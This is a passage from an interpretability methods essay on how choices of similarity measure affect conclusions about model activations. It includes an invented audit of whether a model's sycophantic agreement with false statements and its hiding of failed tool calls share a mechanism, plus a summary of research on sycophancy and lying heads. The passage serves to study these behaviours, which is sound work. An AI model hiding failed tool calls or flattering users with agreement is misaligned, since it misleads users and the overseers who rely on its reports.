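Shuffling can't detect every artefact, so an audit also needs a comparison with unrelated concepts. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) tested a proposed sign of hierarchy on whitened activations for mathematical concepts. If c is the vector for a concept and p is the vector for its parent category, then p should be at right angles to c − p. The measured cosine was −0.67 to −0.68 instead of 0, but it was −0.70 when a random, unrelated concept replaced the parent,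 so the strongly negative value isn't evidence of a relation between a concept and its parent.

The subtraction explains both numbers. For two vectors of equal length whose cosine is ρ,

cos(p, c − p) = −√((1 − ρ)/2)

which is −0.71 when c and p are themselves at right angles. Working backwards, a score of −0.67 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.10 between a concept and its parent, and −0.70 to about 0.02. The vectors therefore contain a faint trace of the relation, but not the predicted structure.

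### Four measures of language sharing in 21 models

*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, by Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, shows how far reasonable measures can disagree. They asked how much models share representations between languages, using 1,012 sentences translated into ten languages and 21 base models with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. They compared four measures:

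- CKA checks whether sentences that are similar to each other in one language are also similar in another.
- ANC correlates each coordinate's values across translated sentences and averages the absolute correlations.
- Dominance keeps the principal components that hold 98% of the variance, fits a normal distribution to each language, and counts the tokens that fit another language better than their own.
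- ILO finds each token's five nearest neighbours by cosine similarity and scores how well the other languages are represented among them.

As an independent check, they fine-tuned each model on English tasks and tested it in the other languages. The table gives this transfer score, the number of components that dominance kept, and the mean cosine similarity between random activations.

| Model | Dominance | ILO | CKA | ANC | Transfer | Components | Random cosine |
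|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 20 | 0.86 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 2 | 0.95 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 3,477 | 0.99 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 1,702 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.99 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 2 | 0.99 |

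XGLM is the clearest case of disagreement. Dominance gives this multilingual model the same score as OPT, which was trained mostly on English, although XGLM transfers much better. ILO places XGLM close to BLOOM-7.1B.

In every model with high dominance, the measure kept only two components, the minimum it allows. Holmström and colleagues trained probes to identify the language from these two components, and the probes did no better than chance. Probes trained on all the remaining components were 96% to 99% accurate. High dominance therefore meant only that the two components lacked information about language, even though that information was easy to find in the others.

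CKA varied only from 0.58 to 0.73 across all 21 models. Holmström and colleagues attribute this to the direction that all activations share, but their formula first subtracts each coordinate's mean, which removes a common offset. A few high-variance directions could still dominate the score. The random cosine is 0.99 for both OPT and Qwen3, so it doesn't show which measures will fail. The number of components depends on the cloud's shape and differs between the two models.

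| Measure | Correlation with transfer | After controlling for model size | p-value within model families |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.014 |
| ANC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| Dominance | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.056 |
| CKA | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.93 |

The last column comes from shuffling transfer scores only among models of the same family, such as the five Qwen3 models. ANC's correlation was no longer significant under this test, so it may reflect differences between families in training data or design. ILO's correlation remained significant, but with five families the evidence is modest, and ILO may do better partly because both it and transfer depend on how languages mix locally.

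When Holmström and colleagues centred the activations by subtracting their mean, the peak ILO score for individual tokens changed by at most 0.010. For activations averaged over whole sentences, it changed by up to 0.127, with the largest changes in highly anisotropic models. Even so, the uncentred sentence scores correlated with transfer at 0.93, so the ranking of models hardly depended on centring.

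### Cases where the distance hardly mattered

Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, compared distances between words' embeddings with people's ratings of how similar the words are. They did this for Pythia-12B and OLMo-7B, using 339 training checkpoints in total. By default they used Spearman distance, which compares the ranking of the coordinates, because they were worried about rogue dimensions. In Pythia, the match with one set of ratings approached its final level within 10,000 training steps. They got almost identical curves when they repeated these comparisons with cosine and Euclidean distance, but they didn't repeat their tests of grammar and word frequency.

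*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) changed the distance more drastically. Choi and Weber recorded activations from Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B as the models classified the emotions in Reddit comments. Their main distance between two emotions was the accuracy of a classifier trained to tell their activations apart. They used these distances to map the emotions in two dimensions, then compared the map with human ratings of how pleasant and how intense each emotion is. Judged against 2,000 shuffles of the labels, the match was better than chance in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32. The maps also matched the ratings when the distance was instead the cosine distance between the average activations for each emotion.

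The conclusions in these two studies are coarser than those in the multilingual one. They concern an overall pattern across many pairs, so a few pairs can swap ranks without affecting the result. The emotion test also ignores rotation and uniform scaling of the map, so a common offset that shrinks all the cosine distances by about the same factor would not affect its result. Neither study shows that the distances would agree on finer details, for example which emotion is closest to guilt.

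Where the information lies probably matters too. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) found that differences between concepts concentrate in the high-variance directions of the output vocabulary but tend to lie outside the high-variance directions of activations. Euclidean and cosine distance both weight high-variance directions heavily, so they should agree on vocabulary vectors and may both miss information in activations. The language probes fit this account, since they could read language almost everywhere except in the two leading components. Vocabulary embeddings also come before the early blocks that create massive activations.

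Anisotropy alone doesn't separate the two groups. Raw cosine worked for emotions in the middle layers of ordinary language models, where activations are usually anisotropic. Neither study tried whitening, the change most likely to reorder neighbours. An auditor who has tried only Spearman, cosine and Euclidean distance has tested the conclusion only weakly.

### An audit of "these two deceptive behaviours share a mechanism"

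Suppose a model sometimes agrees with users' false statements and sometimes hides failed tool calls. For each behaviour, a developer averages the layer 20 activations at the last token of deceptive answers and subtracts the same average for honest answers. The two difference vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.6, and the developer concludes that the behaviours share a mechanism.

The auditor first has to specify whether the claim is about directions, components or features, because the cosine is evidence only about direction. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, points out that sharing components is independent of sharing directions, since the same attention heads can write different directions and different heads can write the same one. Garg and colleagues also prove that different features can have almost the same direction unless one restricts the lengths of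 their vectors.

It may also be unclear whether both behaviours are deceptive. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) found that behaviour in guessing games and simulated stock trading can look deceptive without the mechanism people propose to explain it. One test is to change what the user knows. If the model hides failed tool calls even from users who can see the error log, it may just be writing the usual success message.

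The auditor then runs the other checks, with these invented results:

| Check | Result | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle honest and deceptive labels | 29% of shuffles give a cosine of 0.6 or more | Weakens it |
| Remove PC1 and repeat | Cosine is 0.4, shuffles stay below 0.1 | Supports a smaller overlap |
| Compare with rude answers | Cosine with each behaviour is below 0.1 | Supports it |
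| Find neighbours by cosine and Mahalanobis distance | 30% in common, about 80% deceptive under both | Narrows it |
| Correlate the two probes' scores | 0.7 on tool reports, 0.2 on false agreement | Narrows it |
| Remove the shared direction | False agreement falls from 40% to 15%, hidden failures stay at 30% | Defeats the causal version |

The first result weakens the claim because meaningless labels could easily have given the same cosine. This is realistic when PC1 holds 90% of the variance and the rest is spread thinly over many directions. Two random differences then lie mostly along PC1, and about 29% of such pairs have a cosine of at least 0.6. Removing PC1, as one can for sparse autoencoders, leaves a smaller similarity that chance doesn't explain. If the developer had picked layer 20 because its cosine was highest, they would also have to use the layer with the highest cosine for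 each shuffle.

If rude answers had also had a cosine of 0.4 with both behaviours, that would have weakened the claim further, because the shared part could then be any departure from the model's usual style.

The low neighbour overlap weakens the claim less, because the claim never depended on which examples were nearest, and most neighbours are deceptive under both distances. The probe scores restrict the claim to certain data, because the two probes are nearly interchangeable on tool reports but not on false agreement. Similarly, if the two groups were close by cosine but far apart by Euclidean distance, the claim would cover only direction and leave strength open. A disagreement between distances weakens a claim when the claim implies that the results should agree, but only narrows it when the second distance measures something the claim doesn't depend on.

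Removing the direction reduces false agreement but not hidden failures, so hidden failures don't depend on that direction. They might depend on another copy of the same information, or on the same attention heads. The evidence still supports the claim that the two behaviours have a partly shared direction at layer 20, which helps cause false agreement.

### The same question in real models

Pandey carried out much of this programme for sycophancy and "factual lying" in twelve models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each task, he ranked attention heads by how much their output differed between the two conditions, then compared the top-ranked heads across the two tasks. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 heads were the same, compared with about one expected by chance. The median overlap across models was 67%.

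The controls are good. Unrelated tasks, such as sentiment, shared 4 to 7 times as many heads as expected by chance, compared with 12 to 25 times for tasks that involve judging correctness. Agreeing with opinions, which have no right answer, used many of the same heads, but the heads wrote in nearly orthogonal directions, with cosines below 0.14 in absolute value. Measuring only cosine would have missed the shared heads.

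But "factual lying" here means the difference between reading true and false statements, not telling lies. When Gemma-2-2B was instructed to lie, only 6 of its top 15 heads were also among the top 15 for sycophancy. This overlap is 5.5 times chance, which is within the range for the unrelated tasks, though some other models had a much larger overlap.

The intervention also narrows the conclusion. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% but barely changed accuracy at judging facts, which went from 69% to 70%. The heads respond to false statements in both tasks, but the model relies on them only to avoid agreeing with the user's errors. Pandey's results are therefore strong evidence that models often register an error before agreeing with it, but weaker evidence that sycophancy and deliberate lying have the same cause.

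### What to report

Yao and colleagues recommend stating what kind of object the claim concerns, how the researcher computed it, where in the model it comes from, and what the claim asserts about it. They also recommend checking the whole analysis, since a single step that depends on angles can limit a method that doesn't otherwise depend on them. Holmström and colleagues would add the mean random cosine and the number of components that explain most of the variance. Readers also need to know which tokens the researcher dropped and which data they used to compute the mean and covariance.

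For the invented audit, a short report could read:

At the last token in layer 20, the mean differences for false agreement and hidden tool failures have a cosine of 0.6, but 29% of label shuffles matched that value. After removing the first principal component, the cosine is 0.4, and all 1,000 label shuffles gave values below 0.1. The 10 nearest neighbours under cosine and Mahalanobis distance overlap by 30%, but about 80% are deceptive under both distances. Removing the shared direction reduced false agreement from 40% to 15% and left hidden tool failures at 30%.

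The report includes the result that failed. If the developer had tried five distances and published only the one with the highest similarity, readers could not have corrected for that selection.
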